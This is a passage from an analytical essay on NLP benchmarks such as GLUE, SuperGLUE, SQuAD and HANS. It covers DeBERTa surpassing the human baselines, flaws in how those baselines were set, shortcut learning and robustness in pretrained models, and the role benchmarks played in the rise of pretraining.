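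DeBERTa scored 95.9 on WSC, and it is unclear how much a special format contributed to that.

### DeBERTa passes the human score by a tenth of a point

He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, got past the human score with 1.5 billion parameters, about a seventh of T5's. Their Microsoft model learns by guessing hidden words, as BERT does, but treats word order differently. BERT adds a word's meaning and its position together into one vector. DeBERTa keeps a content vector *H* and a position vector *P* apart, and scores how much word *i* should draw on word *j* as

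*H*_i·*H*_j + *H*_i·*P*_j|i + *P*_i|j·*H*_j

where *P*_j|i stands for the position of *j* relative to *i*. (The formula leaves out some learned weights.) The first term compares the two words, and the other two take account of how far apart they are. "Deep" and "learning", for instance, are much more closely related when they are next to each other than when they are in different sentences.

DeBERTa's method was general and also improved results on benchmarks outside SuperGLUE. The researchers retrained a small RoBERTa on the same text as a DeBERTa of similar size. DeBERTa scored 86.3 on MNLI, against 84.9 for RoBERTa, and 82.5 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, against 79.5.

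DeBERTa's single model scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, and an ensemble scored 90.3. The single model was enough to pass the human baseline, but its lead of 0.1 points is worth about one question on WSC, so almost any advantage could account for it. One candidate is a fine-tuning technique that slightly disturbs the word vectors and trains the network to give the same output anyway. It added 0.8 points to the average on GLUE's development sets. If it added even a quarter of that on SuperGLUE, the single model would have scored below the human baseline without it. The technique isn't specific to SuperGLUE, though, so using it doesn't make the result less general.

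Another entry, T5+Meena, had also passed the human score by 6 January 2021, with 90.2. Pengcheng He and colleagues called DeBERTa's result "an important milestone toward general AI", but added that the model was nowhere near human-level language understanding.

The scores on individual tasks are less impressive. T5's figures here are from the January 2021 leaderboard, where its average was 89.3.

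| Task | RoBERTa | T5 | DeBERTa, ensemble | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.1 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| CB | 92.9 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| COPA | 90.6 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 100 |
| MultiRC | 68.5 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | 90.3 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| RTE | 88.2 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| WiC | 69.9 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | 89.0 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 100 |

People still scored higher than DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa won on the average because it led by 9.1 points on MultiRC. That lead contributed 1.1 points to the average, about twice DeBERTa's overall margin of 0.5. Without MultiRC, people would have led by 93.1 to 92.3. Even RoBERTa had beaten people on MultiRC, so the human score on that task needs checking.

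### What is wrong with the human scores

In MultiRC, each question comes with a list of possible answers, each labelled true or false. Declerck and colleagues found many errors in these labels. One paragraph reports that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at 81. For the question of how old he was, "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labelled true, but "81" is labelled false. One of MultiRC's two measures gives credit for a question only if every judgment matches its label, so a careful reader would get no credit for this one. A model can do better than chance on such items if the errors follow patterns that also occur in the training set.

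In 2020, Raffel and colleagues similarly thought T5's large leads on MultiRC and ReCoRD might mean that the measures favoured machines.

Pay for the human annotators also varied a lot. Annotators for ReCoRD earned about $3.60 an hour, while Wang and colleagues paid about $23.75 an hour for the tasks they tested themselves. The pay for MultiRC is unknown. The human score on BoolQ comes from a small sample and has a standard error of about 3 points, so DeBERTa's 1.4-point lead there could easily be due to chance.

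WiC has a different problem, which is that people disagree about when two uses of a word have the same meaning. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, researchers asked 25 participants to label six WiC items. On three of the six, most participants disagreed with the official answer. For one of these, the official answer is that "fall" has the same meaning in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work". Six items are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the top five systems on the leaderboard in 2023 all scored between 77.1 and 77.7 on WiC, which could mean that they had reached the highest score the labels allow.

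Some of the flaws favor people. As on GLUE, a majority vote of five workers raises the human score, and on COPA and WSC, where people scored 100, all the voters had done at least as well as the median worker during practice. Declerck and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't show that people are better than the models either, and conclude only that nobody had made a fair comparison.

These problems greatly affect the date when models passed the human score. If that score were one point lower, T5 would have passed it in October 2019, and if it were one point higher, even the DeBERTa ensemble would have been below it in January 2021. The problems affect the rise in model scores much less, since BERT, T5 and DeBERTa were all scored on the same test with the same labels. Better models may have learned some of the labelling errors, but that can hardly explain a gain of 28 points on COPA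 or 32 on WSC.

### GPT-3 without the training sets

All the systems described so far were fine-tuned on SuperGLUE's training examples. OpenAI instead tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, by few-shot prompting, with 32 examples of each task in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports the scores, which are the clearest evidence of what a general method could do without fine-tuning on the benchmark's training sets.

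| Task and measure | GPT-3, 32 examples | BERT-large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, accuracy | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB, accuracy | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| COPA, accuracy | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC, F1 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 88.2 |
| ReCoRD, F1 | 91.1 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| RTE, accuracy | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC, accuracy | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| WSC, accuracy | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
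| SuperGLUE average | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 beat fine-tuned BERT-large by 2.8 points on SuperGLUE, using 256 examples in total where BERT had used about 125,000. On the development sets, it needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT. Its average was almost the same as the 71.5 that BERT with related-task training had scored when SuperGLUE came out a year earlier. GPT-3 was the best model without fine-tuning in 2020, but it still scored 18 points below people, and the systems that saturated SuperGLUE were fine-tuned.

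The gap between GPT-3 and T5, the best fine-tuned system, is not an exact measure of the value of the training sets, because the two models differ in more than fine-tuning. GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, which tends to be a disadvantage on tasks like these, but it has about 16 times as many parameters.

GPT-3's results were also uneven. It came within 3 points of the best system on COPA and ReCoRD, where the right answer is usually the most natural way to continue or complete a text. On WiC it did no better than guessing, even after the team tried several ways of phrasing the task. It was also weak on RTE and CB, which, like WiC, involve judging how two pieces of text relate. Labelled examples seem to have mattered most for tasks that are unlike ordinary text prediction.

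*It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) challenges the idea that learning from a few examples takes a model as large as GPT-3. It tests a method called PET, which gets 32 labelled examples per task, as GPT-3 does, but trains on them. PET turns each example into text with a blank to fill in. For BoolQ, the text is the passage and the question, followed by "Answer:" and the blank. PET also uses up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task, taken from SuperGLUE's training sets with the labels removed, so it depends more on the benchmark's data than GPT-3 does.

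### What SuperGLUE can still measure

In 2023, prompted models still scored below fine-tuned ones. Declerck and colleagues cite ChatGPT scores of 85.2 on RTE and 64.6 on WiC, with no examples in the prompt. Both are about 15 points above GPT-3's scores but below those of the leading fine-tuned systems. On COPA, ChatGPT scored only 58.0, while GPT-3 had scored 92.0. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at cause and effect, so the difference probably comes more from how each team posed the questions.

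SuperGLUE can no longer rank the strongest models, but small ones still have room to improve on it. T5 with 220 million parameters scored 13.6 points below people, and the 60-million version scored 12.9 points lower still, so the test separates models of this size well. Researchers still use benchmarks from this period to compare small encoders, which are BERT-like networks that read text without generating it. In 2026, for example, Park, Lee and Kang used GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 to find out when further pretraining stops helping.

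## Did the gains carry over to new data and harder tests?

If pretraining was a general method, its gains should also appear on data that no team had tuned for. In tests between 2017 and 2021, systems that did well on SQuAD and GLUE usually did well on new questions of the same kind. But many of them failed, sometimes completely, on questions designed to catch systems that took shortcuts.

### New questions for old SQuAD systems

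By 2020, teams had been competing on SQuAD for almost four years, so some of their progress might have been specific to its test questions. To check this, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) created four new test sets for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They followed the original procedure closely, with the same instructions and pay (adjusted for inflation) for crowdworkers, and collected about 8,000 to 10,000 questions per set. One set used Wikipedia articles from the same list as SQuAD's. The others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The team then ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard on the new questions, exactly as submitted.

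They split the difference between a system's error on the old test and on a new one into three parts:

*L*_S − *L*_S′ = (*L*_S − *L*_D) + (*L*_D − *L*_D′) + (*L*_D′ − *L*_S′)

Here *S* is the old test and *D* is the wider population of questions it came from. *S*′ and *D*′ are the equivalents for the new test. The first part is overfitting to the old test, which can happen when teams keep the changes that raise their test score. The second is the difference between the two populations of questions. The third is sampling noise, about 0.6 F1 points. On the new Wikipedia set, the second part should be close to zero because the articles and the procedure are nearly the same as for the old test, so a big drop would point to overfitting.

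The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 examples. The table gives F1 scores. The human score in the SQuAD column comes from the development set.

| System | SQuAD 1.1 | New Wikipedia | Amazon reviews | Drop on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
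| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| People (the researchers) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

Results on the new Wikipedia questions showed no sign of overfitting to the old test. Scores differed from the old ones by 1.5 points on average. Human scores fell by 2.7 points, as much as XLNet's, so the new questions are probably just a little harder or noisier. Each extra point on the old test came with about 0.92 points on the new one, all the way up the leaderboard. If teams had been fitting their systems to the old test, the latest systems should have gained less and less on the new one.

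The systems did worse on the other three sets, losing an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. People lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on the same sets. The team tried to explain the systems' losses by differences in answer types and the reasoning needed, but these differences accounted for very little. On Reddit, for example, the change in answer types predicts a loss of only 2 or 3 points.

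Even so, progress on SQuAD carried over to the Amazon reviews. BERT-large beat BiDAF by 15.5 points on SQuAD and by 24.6 on the reviews. Purpose-built and pretrained systems fell close to the same trend line, so a SQuAD score was a good guide to the Amazon score for both. This is a point in favour of benchmark-specific work, because the layers that teams designed for SQuAD in 2017 also helped with other texts, as long as the task was still to find an answer in a paragraph.

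Some systems did not follow the trend. XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 EM points on the New York Times test set, while a close variant, XLNet-123, did much better. No one could have predicted this difference from their SQuAD scores. Extra training data also helped some systems. The best system trained on six question-answering datasets beat every SQuAD-only system on the Reddit and Amazon test sets, but many others trained on the same six gained little or nothing.

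The researchers scored 95.1 on SQuAD, 3.9 points above the official human score, so the systems that passed the official score in 2018 were still behind people who had practised. XLNet only matched the researchers on SQuAD, and it scored 10 points below them on the Amazon test set.

### Pretrained models lost less when the text changed

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared pretrained and older models more directly, using seven datasets covering sentiment, sentence similarity, reading comprehension and inference. For each task they trained models on text from one source and tested them on text from another, such as short reviews by film critics and long reviews by ordinary viewers. The older models included networks that used ready-made word vectors such as GloVe.

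Pretrained models' scores usually fell less than those of earlier models when the test data came from a new source. On one sentence-similarity test, an LSTM's score fell by over 35% when the source changed, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT-base model trained only on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

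It is less clear why pretraining helped. Larger versions of BERT lost at least as much performance on new data as smaller ones. RoBERTa did better than BERT-large, and Hendrycks and colleagues attributed this to its larger and more varied pretraining text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, since GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion.

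The advantage may not extend to every kind of change. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that the pretrained ones were less robust to noisy data than older ones.

### GLUE's diagnostic set

GLUE also includes a set of sentence pairs that does not count towards the main score. Experts wrote the pairs to cover many features of language and labelled each with the features it tests. Teams run their MNLI system on this set. The score is a correlation, so guessing gets about 0 and a perfect system gets 1.

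In early July 2019, when the best GLUE score was already 1.3 points above the human score, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 0.42 on this set, against 0.80 for people. Systems had improved on some features, such as double negation, but did no better than chance, or worse, on others. Some of the hard examples involve words that reverse the usual direction of an inference. "I have a cat" implies "I have a pet", but "I have no pets" implies "I have no cats". A system that has learned to go from the specific to the general will get the second inference backwards.

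SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set but merged two of its three labels. On that version, BERT scored 23 after fine-tuning on the small RTE dataset and 38 if it trained on MNLI first (scores are multiplied by 100). People scored 77, so training on MNLI first closed only about a quarter of the gap between BERT and people.

### A shortcut based on word overlap

Some of these failures have a simple explanation. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference systems were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. Take these two pairs:

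| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No |

Both pairs contain almost the same words, so a system that only checks for overlap will answer "yes" to both. It will get the first one right, and nobody will notice that it ignored the word order.

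MNLI's training set encourages this shortcut, which gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs with complete overlap and the wrong one for only 261. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence has a negation and the second does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A system can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation, without unlearning the first.

To catch systems that use the shortcut, the researchers built a test called HANS. It has 30,000 pairs made from templates. Half of them follow from the first sentence, as the shortcut predicts, and half do not. Besides general word overlap, it tests two narrower versions of the shortcut:

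- **Subsequence:** the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the second sentence is a complete grammatical part of the first, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

They tested BERT-base and three older systems, all trained on MNLI. Every system was nearly perfect on the pairs where the shortcut works, but most scores on the other pairs were under 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did better than the other systems on the general word-overlap pairs, but it got 0% on the simplest kind, where the subject and object swap places ("The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge").

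Crowdworkers also found some of HANS hard, getting 76% right, while three linguists got 97%. But the crowdworkers made about as many mistakes when the second sentence followed from the first as when it didn't, so they were probably not relying on word overlap.

The researchers blame the training data more than the network. Other work had found that the same pretrained BERT could tell subjects from objects when choosing verb forms, so it probably had the grammatical information but had not learned to use it for inference. To test this, they added 30,000 pairs made from HANS's templates to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1 to 84.4.

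BERT may partly have memorised the templates. When the researchers left some templates out of the extra data, BERT did well on some of the missing ones and badly on others. For example, it got 0% on passive sentences where the answer is "yes", apparently because it had only seen passives where the answer is "no".

### One hundred copies of BERT

An experiment by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, helps to separate the effects of pretraining and MNLI on this behaviour. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, using the same pretrained network and training examples each time. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the small output layer and in the order of the examples.

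| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS word overlap, answer is "yes" | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS word overlap, answer is "no" | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Only the pairs that swap subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |

The copies performed almost identically on MNLI. All 100 answered 6,526 of its 9,815 development questions correctly, and all 100 got the same 526 wrong. But on HANS they ranged from ignoring word order almost completely to taking some account of it.

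All the copies had the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain the differences between them. It did give them enough knowledge of grammar to make better behaviour possible, since some runs behaved better without any extra data. A system can answer nearly all of MNLI's training examples correctly with either behaviour, so which one a copy learned depended on accidents such as the order of the examples. Scores on MNLI's test questions did not reveal the difference either, so a team that kept the run with the best MNLI score would have had little idea how well it handled word order.

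Even the best copy had not fully learned the right rule, since its score of 55% is only a little better than guessing. But it wasn't just guessing, because every copy got at least 93% of the "yes" pairs right. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), cites a finding that the copies that used grammar and those that ignored it had settled into separate regions of the space of possible solutions. This suggests that the copies had learned two distinct strategies, rather than one strategy that some had learned a little better.

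All 100 copies did badly on the two narrower shortcuts. On pairs where the answer is "no", none got above 14% for the subsequence shortcut or 24% for the constituent shortcut. MNLI has only 72 training examples that contradict the subsequence shortcut and 58 that contradict the constituent one, which may be too few for any copy to learn from.

### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

Other tests had found shortcuts in reading comprehension before BERT existed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph:

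1. They changed the question so that it asked about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. They picked a false answer, such as "Central Park".
3. They turned the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

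This produced up to five sentences per question. In the main test, the researchers tried each sentence on a system and counted only its worst answer. The average F1 score of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The human score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because counting the worst of several attempts magnifies the effect of ordinary slips. When the researchers instead used one sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the systems still lost about 29.

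All 16 systems were older than BERT, so these numbers don't cover fully pretrained models. Miller and colleagues later tested their larger collection of systems, including BERT and XLNet, on the same attack. Each extra F1 point on SQuAD came with about 1.5 extra points on the version with distracting sentences, though individual systems varied a lot. If that trend holds from the average of the 16 older systems, a system with BERT-large's 92.7 on SQuAD would score about 60 on the attack, which would be a big improvement but still well below human performance.

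### An argument test that BERT could pass without the argument

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found an even more extreme case. In the test they studied, a model gets a claim and a reason and must choose which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

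BERT-large's best run scored 77%, close to the 79.8% scored by people without training. But it could still score 71% when it saw only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason. One clue was the word "not". In 64% of the questions, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was the right one 61% of the time. BERT also found other clues of this kind.

Niven and Kao removed the clues by adding a second copy of every question with the claim reversed. In the copy of the example, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, so the other assumption becomes the right one. Each assumption is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone doesn't help identify the answer. BERT's best score dropped to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

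"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes the fine-tuned copies it tested, but it is weaker evidence about the pretrained network. The training set had only 1,210 arguments, and clues in their wording made them easy to get right without following the argument. SWAG had the same problem, since BERT could often find the right ending without reading the scene.

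### Why the two kinds of test disagree

BERT lost no accuracy when moved from telephone conversations to letters, yet it mixed up who paid whom. The main reason is probably that the new texts kept the old shortcuts. Crowdworkers wrote MNLI's second sentences for every kind of text, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that this way of collecting data is why counterexamples to word overlap are so rare. If so, a system can rely on overlap in both telephone conversations and letters. The new SQuAD sets also used the original instructions. These tests can show whether a system depends on a particular source of text, but they are poor at catching shortcuts that come from how people wrote the questions.

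HANS has the opposite weakness. Pairs that the shortcut gets wrong make up half of HANS but fewer than one in a thousand examples in MNLI's training set. A score near zero on these pairs shows that a system follows the shortcut, but not how often it would go wrong on ordinary text. The distracting sentences added to SQuAD have the same weakness, since few Wikipedia paragraphs end with a false answer to a slightly different question.

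The results suggest that the gains carried over only in part. Pretrained models handled new sources of text better than older systems did, which work on any one benchmark would not easily explain. But fine-tuning on a benchmark's examples also led the models to rely on patterns that predicted the right answer only because of how those examples were made. The benchmark's own test contained the same patterns, so relying on them raised scores.

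### How later models did

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that pretraining reduced the problem by helping models learn from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut, and that larger models and more pretraining data helped further. Models still did badly on patterns that the training data did not cover at all.

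*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists scores for fine-tuned models on HANS's word-overlap pairs, including 98.95 for the largest T5 and 98.48 for a small version of DeBERTa. These scores are impressive only if they include the pairs where the answer is "no", since BERT already averaged 96% on the others.

Scores for prompted models are easier to interpret, because *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports "yes" and "no" pairs separately. On pairs where the answer is "no", GPT-4 scored 92 to 94% for word overlap, 46 to 48% for subsequences and 35 to 49% for constituents. It therefore largely avoided the general word-overlap shortcut but not the two narrower ones. Because GPT-4 was prompted, fine-tuning on MNLI can't be the only cause of such errors. Some of the subsequence pairs are hard for people too, such as "The judges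 heard the actors resigned" followed by "The judges heard the actors".

Misleading text still lowered GPT-4's score in a test related to Jia and Liang's. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used questions that require combining several facts, and added whole paragraphs that supported a wrong answer. On a sample of 250 questions, GPT-4 lost 7.2 F1 points with two such paragraphs and 14.1 with four. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these results describe only the models of 2023 and 2024.

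RoBERTa scored 86.7% on the original version of the argument test, above the 79.8% of untrained people. That version still contains the clues, so the score alone does not show whether RoBERTa followed the arguments better than BERT or just found more clues.

### Which tests still separated the models in 2021

Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, looked at saturation question by question. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it helps examiners work out how much each question reveals about a student. The chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

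*p* = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models, and γ is the chance that a very weak model gets it right.

Suppose that γ is 0.25 and α is 2, and compare two models with abilities 3 and 4. On an easy question with β = 0, their chances of success are 99.8% and almost 100%, so the question is of little use in telling them apart. On a hard question with β = 3, their chances are 62.5% and 91%. A test is useful for comparing strong models if it has many hard questions like this.

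The researchers applied this to 29 datasets, using 18 pretrained models, each saved at five stages of training. For every question, they measured how steeply the curve was rising at the ability level of the best model, a version of ALBERT. Quoref (reading comprehension), HellaSwag and MC-TACO (common sense about time) were the most useful for telling strong models apart. SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank, the inference task that SuperGLUE calls CB, were of little use for this. The CommitmentBank result is shaky because its test set here had only 28 questions.

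A model's distance from the human score was a poor guide to how much room a test had left to separate the best models. Across the 22 datasets with a human score, the correlation between RoBERTa's shortfall and this remaining room was only 0.21. On MNLI, for example, RoBERTa was still 2.3 points below people, but the test had nearly stopped separating the best models. The estimates of remaining room, and so the ranking of datasets, hardly changed when the researchers left out RoBERTa, ALBERT and another strong model.

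Vania and colleagues suggest that when a test stops separating models, either the models have mastered the skill as far as anyone can, or the test doesn't isolate the skill properly. For MNLI, the hundred copies of BERT point to the second explanation, because their MNLI scores varied by only 1.2 points while their handling of word order varied by 50.

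## Did the benchmarks steer the invention of pretraining?

Pretraining is a general method, but researchers may have developed it because it raised benchmark scores. GLUE probably had little influence on its invention. Researchers had been pretraining language models and fine-tuning them since 2015, and ELMo led the SQuAD leaderboard five months before GLUE came out. Older benchmarks are more likely to have steered it, since researchers used them to test each step. GLUE's influence is clearer after BERT, when its leaderboard led teams to refine an existing method.

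### Pretraining before GLUE

Word vectors such as GloVe, learned from unlabelled text, provided starting weights for a system's first layer. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) used unlabelled text to train a whole network. They trained an LSTM either to predict the next word or to read a text and then reproduce it. They then used the resulting weights to start a classifier, and updated all of them as they trained it on labelled examples.

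On IMDB, a set of film reviews to sort into positive and negative, the second exercise cut the error from 13.5% to 7.2%. On a smaller set of reviews from the site Rotten Tomatoes, adding 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon film reviews to the exercise cut the error from 20.3% to 16.7%. Dai and Le reported strong results on all four of their datasets, and thought it significant that one method had achieved them, because the earlier records belonged to several different methods. GLUE's makers later promoted the same goal of a single method that does well across many tasks.

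Two papers took up the idea in 2016. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* starts from Dai and Le's next-word prediction and reports that it helped a lot on every dataset tested. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* describes training one language model on the source language and another on the target language, then using them as starting points for the two halves of a translation system.

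Yet most teams still trained their systems from scratch, apart from the word vectors. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, blamed a lack of know-how. A pretrained network tended to overfit small datasets and to forget what it had learned as soon as fine-tuning began. Their system, ULMFiT, dealt with this in several steps:

1. Pretrain an LSTM to predict the next word on 103 million words of Wikipedia.
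2. Continue the same exercise on text from the target task.
3. Add a classifier and train only the last layer at first, then bring in one more layer on each pass.
4. Change the lower layers more slowly. Each layer's learning rate is the rate of the layer above divided by 2.6, so if the top layer's rate is 0.01, the next two get about 0.0038 and 0.0015.

ULMFiT beat the best earlier results on six classification datasets. It lowered the best error rate on IMDB from 5.9% to 4.6%. With 100 labelled reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on ten times as many.

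Benchmarks did influence this work. Howard and Ruder tuned their settings on IMDB and then used almost the same ones on the other five datasets. They also took inspiration from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that began as a benchmark for computer vision. Vision researchers were by then routinely pretraining models on it before fine-tuning them for other tasks, and Howard and Ruder called language modelling "a counterpart of ImageNet for NLP". ImageNet therefore helped to inspire pretraining for language, though more through its training data than its leaderboard.

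Benchmarks for text prediction contributed too. Peters and colleagues trained ELMo on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a text collection for comparing language models by perplexity. They borrowed the design of a network that had done well on it and halved its layer sizes to reduce the computation it needed. The smaller network's perplexity was 39.7, compared with 30.0 for the original. ULMFiT likewise used a record-setting language model and a standard text collection for testing such models. People had spent years improving prediction scores on these benchmarks, which gave the pretraining researchers networks they could use almost unchanged.

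In the timeline below, everything above the bold row came before GLUE.

| Date | Step | Tests used |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | Word vectors (word2vec, GloVe) | Word analogies, word similarity |
| November 2015 | Dai and Le's pretrained LSTMs | Film reviews, newsgroup posts, Wikipedia topics |
| May 2016 | The same pretraining with a new fine-tuning method | Film and product reviews, news topics |
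| November 2016 | Pretraining for systems that write text | Translation, summarisation |
| November 2017 | ELMo ensemble leads the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard | SQuAD |
| January 2018 | ULMFiT | Six classification datasets, including IMDB |
| February 2018 | ELMo paper | SQuAD, SNLI and four others |
| **April 2018** | **GLUE comes out** | |
| June 2018 | GPT | 12 datasets, many of them in GLUE |
| October 2018 | BERT | GLUE, SQuAD, SWAG, named entities |
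| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Prediction error, and tasks without fine-tuning |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | GLUE, SQuAD, school English exams |
| January 2020 | Scaling laws | Prediction error |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Prediction error, SuperGLUE and many others |

GLUE is unlikely to have prompted GPT, which came out two months later. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019), GPT's pretraining alone took a month, which leaves only a few weeks for everything else. OpenAI's interest in language models also predates GLUE. Howard and Ruder cite a 2017 paper by Radford and others at OpenAI for the finding that a language model picks up sentiment.

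BERT came six months after GLUE, so GLUE could more easily have influenced it. But BERT's main ingredients were older, and Kenton Lee, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on ELMo.

### What GLUE could have changed

Wang and colleagues wanted GLUE to "favor and encourage" models that share knowledge across tasks. They expected a good score to require sharing trained parameters between tasks, which their best baseline did.

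GPT and BERT overtook GLUE's baseline while sharing knowledge between tasks only through pretraining. Training on all the tasks together helped MT-DNN, but RoBERTa later outscored MT-DNN without it. GLUE's makers were right that training from scratch would stop being competitive, but they already had good evidence for this because their baseline used ELMo, which was pretrained.

GLUE was also, to some extent, a product of pretraining research. Two of its creators had already done the kind of work they hoped to encourage. Samuel Bowman had co-written a 2017 paper on learning sentence representations from unlabelled text, and Felix Hill had published similar work in 2016.

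GLUE may have mattered more for the kinds of models it allowed. Before GLUE, researchers usually tested general sentence models on SentEval, which only accepts systems that turn each sentence into a single vector on its own. GPT and BERT read both sentences of a pair together, so words in one can affect how the network represents words in the other. Devlin and colleagues also warn that BERT's summary vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until after fine-tuning. On SentEval, BERT would have had to compete without some of its main strengths.

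Another rival, decaNLP, turned ten tasks into question answering and banned task-specific parameters, which would have ruled out BERT's output layers. GLUE had neither restriction. Without GLUE, BERT could still have shown its strength on SQuAD and on the separate datasets that GLUE had collected, but readers would have had to compare many scores instead of one.

GLUE was also meant for researchers outside the language field. In the 2019 talk *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman explained that these researchers were increasingly testing new techniques on language tasks, but didn't always choose significant open problems. GLUE gave them a ready-made set of such problems, with data, code and scoring. This could plausibly speed up progress by saving newcomers the work of finding good tests. It would affect how quickly a group can show that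 a method works more than whether anyone thinks of the method.

In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues call GLUE a "testbed and showcase" for GPT and BERT, but they attribute the rising scores to larger models, more computation, more data and better network designs. Their preference for simple task formats in SuperGLUE came seven months after BERT, so it could have affected what teams did next, but not the invention of pretraining.

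### Next-sentence prediction

BERT's designers clearly added one part with target tasks in mind, a second training exercise called next-sentence prediction. The network receives two passages and predicts whether the second follows the first. In half the pairs it does, and in the rest it comes from elsewhere in the training text. Devlin and colleagues explain that question answering and natural language inference both depend on how two texts relate, which predicting words doesn't directly teach.

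They tested this by training BERT-base without the exercise, and scores fell on all five tasks. A year later, Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *RoBERTa* and got a different result. The table shows both teams' development scores. RoBERTa's scores without the exercise come from a version in which every input is continuous text from one document.

| Test | BERT's team: with | without | RoBERTa's team: with | without |
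|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 88.4 | 84.9 | not given | not given |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | not given | not given | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| MRPC | 86.7 | 86.5 | not given | not given |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 92.9 | 92.7 |
| School English exams | not given | not given | 64.2 | 65.6 |

The first team's results partly fit its reasoning. The loss was largest on QNLI, where the system compares a question with a sentence, and smallest on SST-2, which has only one sentence per item. But the score on MRPC, where the system also compares two sentences, hardly changed.

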